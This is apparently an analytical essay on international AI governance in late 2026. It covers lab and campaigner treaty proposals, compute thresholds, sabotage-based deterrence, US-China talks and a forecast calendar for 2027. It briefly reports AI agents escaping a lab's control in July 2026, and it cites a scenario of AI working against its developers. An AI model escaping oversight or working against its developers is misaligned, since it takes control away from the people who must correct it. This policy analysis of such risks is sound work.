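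Amodei's legislation would at least give a government the final say. It has five parts: risk assessments, tests and audits, evaluators inside the labs, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace frontier AI development as a whole. Under the speed limits, a lab might wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. In June he had called for compulsory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

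How much power the government would get is less clear. In October, Anthropic reportedly showed members of Congress a draft bill that would have let the government act against an advanced model only if it posed an imminent and catastrophic risk. Critics complained that technology companies were deciding how many deaths were acceptable, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). A narrow test protects companies from arbitrary orders like the one that took Anthropic's models off the market in June. But the danger from a training run is seldom imminent when the run begins, so officials would often have to wait too long to act.

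Anthropic has already invited outside evaluators, and the first results show a weakness in checks that a company controls. In October 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, which may well be true, and METR was free to tell readers about the cuts. But foreign governments would be very unlikely to accept a treaty that let companies withhold evidence in this way. They would want inspectors who could see everything and were bound to secrecy, much like the inspectors chemical companies accepted in the 1990s.

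The labs' interests are clearest in what they rule out. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and expects great benefits from the technology. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but this leaves the judgement to Anthropic. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a cool reception for his ideas elsewhere in the industry. So the proposals may suit Anthropic, but other large companies don't seem to expect to benefit from them.

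### Bans that the strongest countries may not join

The campaigners' appeals contain few clauses. The red-lines organisers suggest that a treaty include a clear list of prohibitions, compliance checks that outsiders can audit, and an independent oversight body. One of their example red lines would forbid any AI system that people can't shut down immediately if they lose control of it. The *Statement on Superintelligence* consists of a single conditional ban.

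A prohibition on superintelligence is hard to enforce because nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists. Scher and colleagues would limit the computing that goes into training instead. Their draft bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations and requires monitoring of runs above 10^22. Engineers estimate the operations in a run with a simple rule:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

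A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) needs about 10^24 operations to train on 2.4 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that training GPT-4 in 2022 took about 20 times as many. The limit is therefore well below what the leading labs have used for years. They could keep selling many of their existing models but couldn't train more powerful ones.

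The inspectors would look for chips. Under the draft, any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need about five years to carry out 10^24 operations, so a secret project of that size would make little progress. Because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing, the draft also bans research that would make training much more efficient or help to create superintelligence. That ban is much harder to verify, because a new algorithm can be stored on a laptop.

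The usual weakness of campaigners' treaties is that the most powerful countries don't join. The MIRI draft deals with this by putting the United States and China in charge, and unlike the landmine ban, it wouldn't work without them. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for it doesn't exist, and the Trump administration's rejection of global governance suggests they are right. They publish the text anyway so that governments have something to work from if a disaster changes their minds.

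Amodei's objection about authoritarian states is weaker against this draft than against a voluntary pause, since the draft would also bind China and let inspectors check its chips. His point about benefits is stronger, because a halt would delay medical discoveries that might come from better models. Whether that delay is worth accepting depends largely on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is.

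### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from a different assumption, that states will protect themselves whether or not they sign anything. If one country were about to build AI that could dominate the others, or that might escape control, its rivals would have good reason to stop it. They could begin with warnings and covert cyberattacks on a training run, then attack the data centre's power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. Each state would know this and hold back from building such AI. The three call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They combine it with controls to keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and with policies to make the United States more competitive.

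This plan would require a country to attack first, based on a guess about what a rival's computers were doing, whereas under nuclear deterrence a country strikes back after an attack, which is hard to miss. Spies can see a new data centre, but an important advance in reinforcement learning may look like ordinary work from outside. A false alarm could start a war the plan was supposed to prevent. Sabotage would also be less effective if a country spread its training over many sites.

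The three reply that this danger already exists, because a frightened government will consider sabotage whatever experts advise. To reduce it, they propose that governments explain in advance what they would attack and why, build data centres far from cities, and perhaps allow inspections in which AI checks a site without revealing its secrets. These suggestions are useful even to people who dislike the rest of the plan. But intelligence agencies would do most of the checking, so the public would learn little about whether it worked. The plan would also leave ordinary military AI, including autonomous weapons, without limits.

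### Should the United States wait for a larger lead?

Some American policy specialists want to extend the United States' lead in AI before negotiating an agreement with China. By some estimates, American labs are six to twelve months ahead, and these specialists would increase that to as much as two years, according to Mahmood. China produces only about 4% as much AI computing power as the United States, and gets most of what it uses from smuggled American chips or through remote access. Better export controls could therefore slow China down. Its leaders might then decide to make a deal before the terms got worse.

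Mahmood objects that arms control has generally worked between equals. The SALT II, START and New START treaties set the same limits for both sides. The specialists are counting on the one exception he allows, in which the weaker country accepts a disadvantage because it has concluded that it can't win.

Unequal deals have some precedent. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five allowed to each of the United States and Britain. Japanese nationalists resented the ratio, and Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up once international controls were in place. The Soviet Union rejected the offer, unwilling to lock in its own inferiority, and tested a bomb three years later.

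China may respond in the same way. It has been slow to accept even the chips that Washington allows it to buy, which suggests it would rather build its own than depend on American permission. A longer lead also wouldn't have prevented the July break-in at Hugging Face, which involved an American company's agents. The lead would make people safer only if American labs used the extra time to slow down, and a government that had just spent two years trying to get ahead might not let them. Amodei would keep the export controls but try to coordinate with China at the same time, which would avoid the delay.

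### Could countries agree even on biological weapons?

Amodei suggested to the Security Council a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which looks like the easiest place to start. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, considers such hopes "disconnected from reality" in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026).

Lewis thinks the parties to an agreement must see the same danger, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after the Cuban missile crisis, and agree that they need to do something about it. He also thinks there must be few of them, because every extra participant makes agreement harder. He would therefore keep the talks out of the UN and wouldn't treat company executives as the equals of states, since this could turn "negotiations into seminars".

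Lewis also doubts that China would negotiate in good faith. In earlier talks on conventional arms, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. Even with good faith, verification would be very difficult. Negotiators once considered restricting breweries because their equipment can also produce biological weapons, and in 1998 the United States bombed a medicine factory in Sudan on evidence that turned out to be wrong. Lewis adds that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because they may infect the attacker, and that AI doesn't change this.

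Only some of this is convincing. Biological weapons have been used more often than Lewis claims. He counts only attacks on a salad bar and in a subway car, but Japan spread plague in China during the Second World War, and letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001. The risk of infecting one's own side may deter a government, but it is less likely to deter a group that wants to kill as many people as possible. China was also more willing to talk than Lewis thought when he wrote in August. The next month it agreed to an incident channel with the United States, although it hasn't accepted any limits.

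His point about verification is the strongest, but it applies mainly to laboratories, because inspectors can test an AI model without visiting the places where biological weapons could be made. The 1972 convention already forbids countries to make these weapons, with or without AI, so a new agreement would be useful only if it required something of AI developers. It could require them to test whether a model helps people make such weapons, and to block that help.

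Developers that publish their models for anyone to download would have more trouble complying, because users can remove the safeguards. Many of the best downloadable models are Chinese, while the leading American labs mostly keep theirs private. China and the United States could easily end up proposing rules that mainly cover each other's models, as Lewis would expect.

### Where the proposals overlap

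People from all three groups worry about AI that improves itself without human control. Kaplan wants to avoid it, Amodei would slow it down, and the MIRI draft would prohibit the research that leads to it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang see it as one of the main reasons a rival might resort to sabotage. Such self-improvement is probably the most promising subject for a limit on AI development, though the groups would need to agree on how to recognise it.

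They also agree that governments should control AI chips, but for different purposes. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would monitor the chips to enforce a halt. *Superintelligence Strategy* would keep them from terrorists, and Amodei would keep the best ones from China. A register of where advanced chips are would help with all three. China might accept one as part of a treaty that also binds the United States, but it has no reason to help enforce US export controls against itself.

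Incident reporting has the widest support, and the United States and China have already agreed to a version of it. Its design also depends on who shapes it, because each proposal sends the information to different people. Xinhua reported that Altman proposed secure channels at the Security Council, which would keep the information among governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts. It also reported Clément Delangue's proposal for compulsory records of agents' actions, which could reach outside researchers as well. So far, only the two governments receive information through the US-China channel.

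## How quickly could the lead change again?

Governments ignored most proposals for an AI agreement when they first appeared, but those proposals could succeed quickly if circumstances changed. The American political scientist John Kingdon explained how this happens in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, notes that Kingdon designed his theory for situations where people can understand the same problem in more than one way. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was such a situation, because the UN's Scientific Panel mainly blamed how developers train AI, while the panel's critics blamed corporate negligence.

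### Policy windows

Kingdon described three streams that mostly run separately: the problems officials worry about, the proposals specialists work on, and politics, including elections and the public mood. A crisis or a change of government can briefly bring them together in what he called a policy window. Someone with a proposal ready can then present it as the answer to the new problem. Once attention moves elsewhere, they may have to wait years for another chance.

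The organisations that do most to shape new laws after a crisis are those that refined their proposals beforehand, according to *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an essay on how AI researchers and campaigners should prepare for crises. A group can therefore gain a lot of influence in a few weeks without any new money or members.

Crises used to matter less in AI policy. In *Looking through a policy window*, Schiff studied 63 US government documents from 2016 to 2020 and found minimal attention to events or indicators that highlighted social and ethical problems. In 2026, the July incident helped bring about a Security Council meeting and the White House Accord by the end of September.

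That autumn, governments mostly accepted measures that somebody had already worked out. The OECD had published a framework for reporting AI incidents in 2025, and companies could copy the accord's layers of control from banks. The campaigners for red lines had no text to offer. But having a text isn't enough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had drafted a whole treaty, and no government took it up. In Kingdon's terms, the institute had a problem and a proposal, but the politics were against it.

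Sometimes an opportunity to change policy arises before anyone has a workable plan. *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process* (Hemesath, 2025) suggests that policymakers then improvise, for example by falling back on the precautionary principle. Improvising favours whoever already has legal powers. The Commerce Department's export order against Anthropic in June 2026 looks like this kind of improvisation, since the department used a trade law to take a product off the market.

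### Do global rules need a crisis?

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that rapid progress on global rules may be possible only after a crisis. The United States and China put national advantage first, other countries want access to the technology, and companies know more about it than the governments that would regulate them. A disaster might change those incentives in a way that better summits won't.

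In their view, four things determine what happens next. People must understand the event as a shared crisis, someone must have accepted authority to act, institutions must already exist to carry out decisions, and the main participants must have compatible interests. They compare three cases:

| Crisis | Who led the response | What followed internationally |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Central banks and finance ministries | The Financial Stability Board and stricter capital rules for banks |
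| WannaCry ransomware, 2017 | Private security firms and national cyber agencies | Clearer norms against attacking hospitals, but few new rules |
| COVID-19 | Mostly national governments | Poor coordination |

The severity of a crisis doesn't determine how well governments cooperate. COVID-19 officially killed more than seven million people, yet WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, more than five years after the emergency began. The financial crisis hurt all the large economies at once and in a way their officials understood, so their governments had similar reasons to act. Poorer countries had little say in the new banking rules, although the crisis affected them too.

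Chernobyl, which Wilkinson and colleagues also mention, may be the most useful comparison. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and five months later governments adopted a convention requiring them to warn one another about nuclear accidents. They didn't adopt a general convention on nuclear safety until 1994. The United States and China agreed on their AI incident channel about two months after the Hugging Face break-in, but a limit on AI development could take far longer.

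Three cases chosen for their variety can't show how often a crisis leads to good rules, and some forecasters are pessimistic. In August 2025, 22 people on the forecasting platform Metaculus gave a 78% chance that the policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than a million people, though the group was very small and the question vague. Wilkinson and colleagues would probably agree that a crisis without preparation is dangerous, since their main advice is to draft treaties and give public AI institutes emergency powers before one happens.

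### A rough base rate

One way to estimate how soon the lead might change is to count how often it has changed already. If it changed three times in the 37 months from November 2023 to December 2026, the average is about once a year. Suppose that changes happen independently and at a constant rate. The chance of at least one in the next 12 months is then

1 − exp(−3 × 12/37) = 1 − exp(−36/37) ≈ 62%

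The answer depends heavily on what counts as a change.

| Changes counted | Which ones | Chance of another within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Paris, February 2025, when investment replaced safety as the main subject; September 2026, when lab executives took their warnings to the Security Council | 48% |
| 3 | Also autumn 2026, when finance officials took charge of the US-China talks on AI | 62% |
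| 5 | Also Seoul, May 2024, when companies set their own risk thresholds; and February 2026, when the Pentagon broke with Anthropic | 80% |

All of these counts are defensible. Someone would leave out the finance officials if they thought Trump and Xi were always going to decide what their countries agreed to, and would leave out the Pentagon's dispute if they thought it was about a contract rather than diplomacy.

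Even if three is the right count, it is so small that a standard 90% confidence interval for the rate gives a chance anywhere from 23% to 92%. The assumption that the events are independent is also doubtful, because the Security Council meeting and the US-China deal happened within days of each other and partly for the same reasons. The lead could also change twice in a year and return to the group that had it before.

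The calculation also treats all the talks as one contest. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the lead hasn't changed since 2023, because the same military powers have been able to block an agreement throughout. The 62% is better read as meaning that the lead is more likely than not to change in either the civilian talks or the US-China talks during 2027.

### Events that could shift influence

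**A serious AI accident** would at first help the frontier labs, because governments would need them to explain what went wrong and to stop it. This advantage could disappear if investigators found that a company had ignored warnings. Campaigners would then have a visible harm and someone to blame, as they did with tobacco. If the accident were a financial panic caused by AI agents, finance ministries and central banks would take over. Chatham House suggests extending the Financial Stability Board's crisis arrangements to such a case. The board is run by the same financial officials who gained influence in 2008.

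A war would favour defence establishments. The United States was already fighting one in Iran in late November 2026, and Barber (2026) notes in *What America Got in Shenzhen* that the leaders' summit statement mentioned neither that war nor the one in Ukraine. So the two governments could still discuss AI when only one of them was at war. But a conflict over Taiwan would probably end the AI talks and make both armies unwilling to accept any limits.

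Reports that enemies are using American models also strengthen the security agencies. In *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*, Hendrix (2026) read out headlines from early September. In one, Anthropic said that Iran had used its model to target US Navy warships. According to another, Houthi forces in Yemen had used Anthropic's AI to try to build ballistic missiles. The obvious response is stricter control over who can use a model, which officials can impose without a treaty. A large cyberattack would probably strengthen the agencies in a similar way, but it would also help any lab that sold the best defences.

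A ruling by the full appeals court in Washington on the Pentagon's remaining designation of Anthropic could shift influence to either the labs or the military. Labs would find it safer to refuse military terms if the court overturned the designation, and would have more reason to accept them if the designation stood. Campaigners have more to gain from Public Citizen's lawsuit, which could give them the labs' internal documents.

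**Democrats won both chambers of Congress** in November 2026, but this hasn't had an effect yet. Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, expects more oversight in 2027, when Democrats will control the committees and be able to issue subpoenas. They can use those powers without the president's approval, so hearings are likely to come before laws.

The day after the election, Hashim (2026) predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Congress would pass a strong AI bill in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. He pointed out that the industry-backed committee Leading the Future had lost the only competitive race it entered, while committees that favour AI safety won. Voters also passed more than 30 local measures to restrict data centres.

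Hashim's forecast depends on Republicans. With the 56 Senate seats he thought possible, Democrats would need four Republican votes to end a filibuster (a delay that takes 60 votes to stop). Trump can still veto any bill, as Revell (2026) reports in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even on Hashim's highest figures, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a bill that would have been unthinkable a year earlier. That is possible, since Trump has already signed the accord, but compulsory approval would go much further.

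The election would affect an agreement mainly through American law, because Congress doesn't negotiate with other countries. A law on testing, for example, would give diplomats a standard they could propose to other governments.

Going public gives the labs more money and makes more people depend on their success. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. Anthropic's total is 650 times what Leading the Future said it raised in 2025, though the company will presumably spend most of the money on computing. ABC15's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) mentions investors' fears of a bubble and public anxiety about AI.

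A listed company must also tell investors about serious risks, and shareholders can sue if it hides them, so campaigners and foreign governments will learn things they wouldn't have before. But executives who want to delay a model will have to explain the lost revenue every three months. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh the public interest against profit, but shareholders can still sell their shares. A crash in AI shares would weaken the labs' structural power, perhaps quickly.

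A **government takeover of a lab** would change the question, because company expertise would become state expertise. Whether the military gained would depend on which department took control. In a recent precedent, the US government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. President Truman also seized the country's steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he lacked the power to do so.

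Stock market listings make it harder for the US government to buy an AI lab outright, since Anthropic alone is now worth more than the roughly $1 trillion the United States spent on defence in 2026. But the government may not need to own a lab. The June export order let it control Anthropic's main products without buying any shares.

### What earlier forecasts got right

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He thought a private start-up couldn't protect the technology from spies or handle its military consequences. He expected an arrangement like the Pentagon's relationship with large arms makers rather than formal nationalisation.

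He was right that Washington would become much more worried around 2026 and that security agencies would want to see new models early. But the labs have so far not merged into a national project under government control, as he predicted. They are selling shares to the public instead. More than a year remains before his deadline, but the government would have to move very fast to meet it.

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, the Pentagon starts working directly with the leading American lab in late 2026, while China brings its best researchers together in one national effort. In October 2027 a leaked memo reveals that the lab's AI may be working against its developers, and a joint committee of company and government officials takes charge. Kokotajlo and his co-authors called 2027 their most likely year but not a firm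 prediction.

Some of this happened early. The Pentagon signed agreements with four leading AI companies in 2025. In July 2026, more than a year before the fictional leak, the public learned that AI agents had escaped a lab's control. Trump's proposed safety board resembles the committee in the story. There is no public evidence that China has merged its labs. In both forecasts, security officials gain power as AI improves, and neither has finance officials leading the talks with China.

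On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the question *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* covers treaties that control or monitor AI development. In October 2024, users gave a 20% chance by 2030 and 37% by 2040. Their figure for 2030 was 19% in July 2025 and 16% in August, with 25% for 2035. They had given a treaty in 2025 a 1% chance, and none came, but this is little evidence of their accuracy because almost anyone would have predicted it.

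On a stricter question, 29 Metaculus forecasters in June 2026 gave a 5% chance that the two countries would sign a treaty limiting artificial general intelligence before 2030. All these forecasts predate the September deal on an incident channel, which wouldn't count as a treaty under either question but might justify slightly higher odds.

A 16% chance by 2030 is roughly 3% or 4% a year, compared with 62% for a change in the lead. Both estimates could be about right, because groups can gain and lose influence many times before two rival governments accept a binding limit.

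### The calendar for 2027

Each meeting is a chance to check which group is gaining influence. The table lists results that would be hard to explain unless a particular group had gained influence.

| When | Meeting | If frontier labs are gaining | If civil society is gaining | If defence establishments are gaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 3 January | New US Congress | A law overrides state rules and relies on auditors whom companies hire | Labs need approval to release their strongest models, or must pay for damage | The National Security Agency leads all testing |
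| No fixed date | US-China SI Dialogue | Labs help to define an incident | The governments publish incident reports | Officers join the talks |
| Probably March and around the start of September | CCW expert group, Geneva | Labs submit test results and states cite them | Rules on reliability return to the text | The text leaves all testing to each country |
| 3–4 May | Second Global Dialogue, New York | The common understandings endorse industry standards | They contain a ban or a legal duty on companies | They exclude domestic surveillance as well as weapons |
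| 21–22 June | AI summit, Geneva | Executives meet leaders in private and offer new voluntary promises | Campaigners see drafts, and the text changes | Security agencies get the follow-up work |
| Perhaps July to September | Next REAIM summit | Labs set terms for military use of their models | The text asks for outside checks on armed forces | The United States and China endorse principles that each army interprets for itself |

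The dates for the two military forums are estimates. The CCW group has usually met in March and around the start of September. REAIM summits have been 19 and 17 months apart, so a similar gap would put the next one between July and September.

The Global Dialogue is the first of the large civilian meetings, and much of the bargaining will happen before it opens. The Center on International Cooperation expects the months between the two meetings to determine whether wide participation can produce a common political understanding. Drafts from March or April would therefore be better evidence of influence than the speeches in May. António Guterres also leaves office as UN Secretary-General at the end of 2026, and campaigners can't assume that his successor will give AI the same attention.

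Switzerland has given both companies and campaigners reasons for hope about the June summit. Speaking for about 40 countries in July 2026, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti called for "genuinely multi-stakeholder" processes, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). That phrase covers companies as well as charities, so the guest list for the closed sessions will show how Switzerland interprets it. Rösti also wanted AI firmly grounded in human rights, La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports. Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist and former head of the CERN laboratory, is in charge of carrying out the plans, with nearly six million francs from the government, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Her appointment might give scientists a larger part than they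 had in New Delhi.

The US-China talks have the least predictable timetable. The trade truce they are tied to runs out around 10 January. Trump and Xi could meet before then at the G20 summit in Miami, planned for 14 and 15 December, and again in 2027 at the G20 summit that Britain will host. If the AI dialogue continues after the truce lapses, AI will have become important enough to discuss without the trade talks. If Bessent's team hands the dialogue to the National Security Council or the Pentagon, security officials will have regained the control they lost under Trump.
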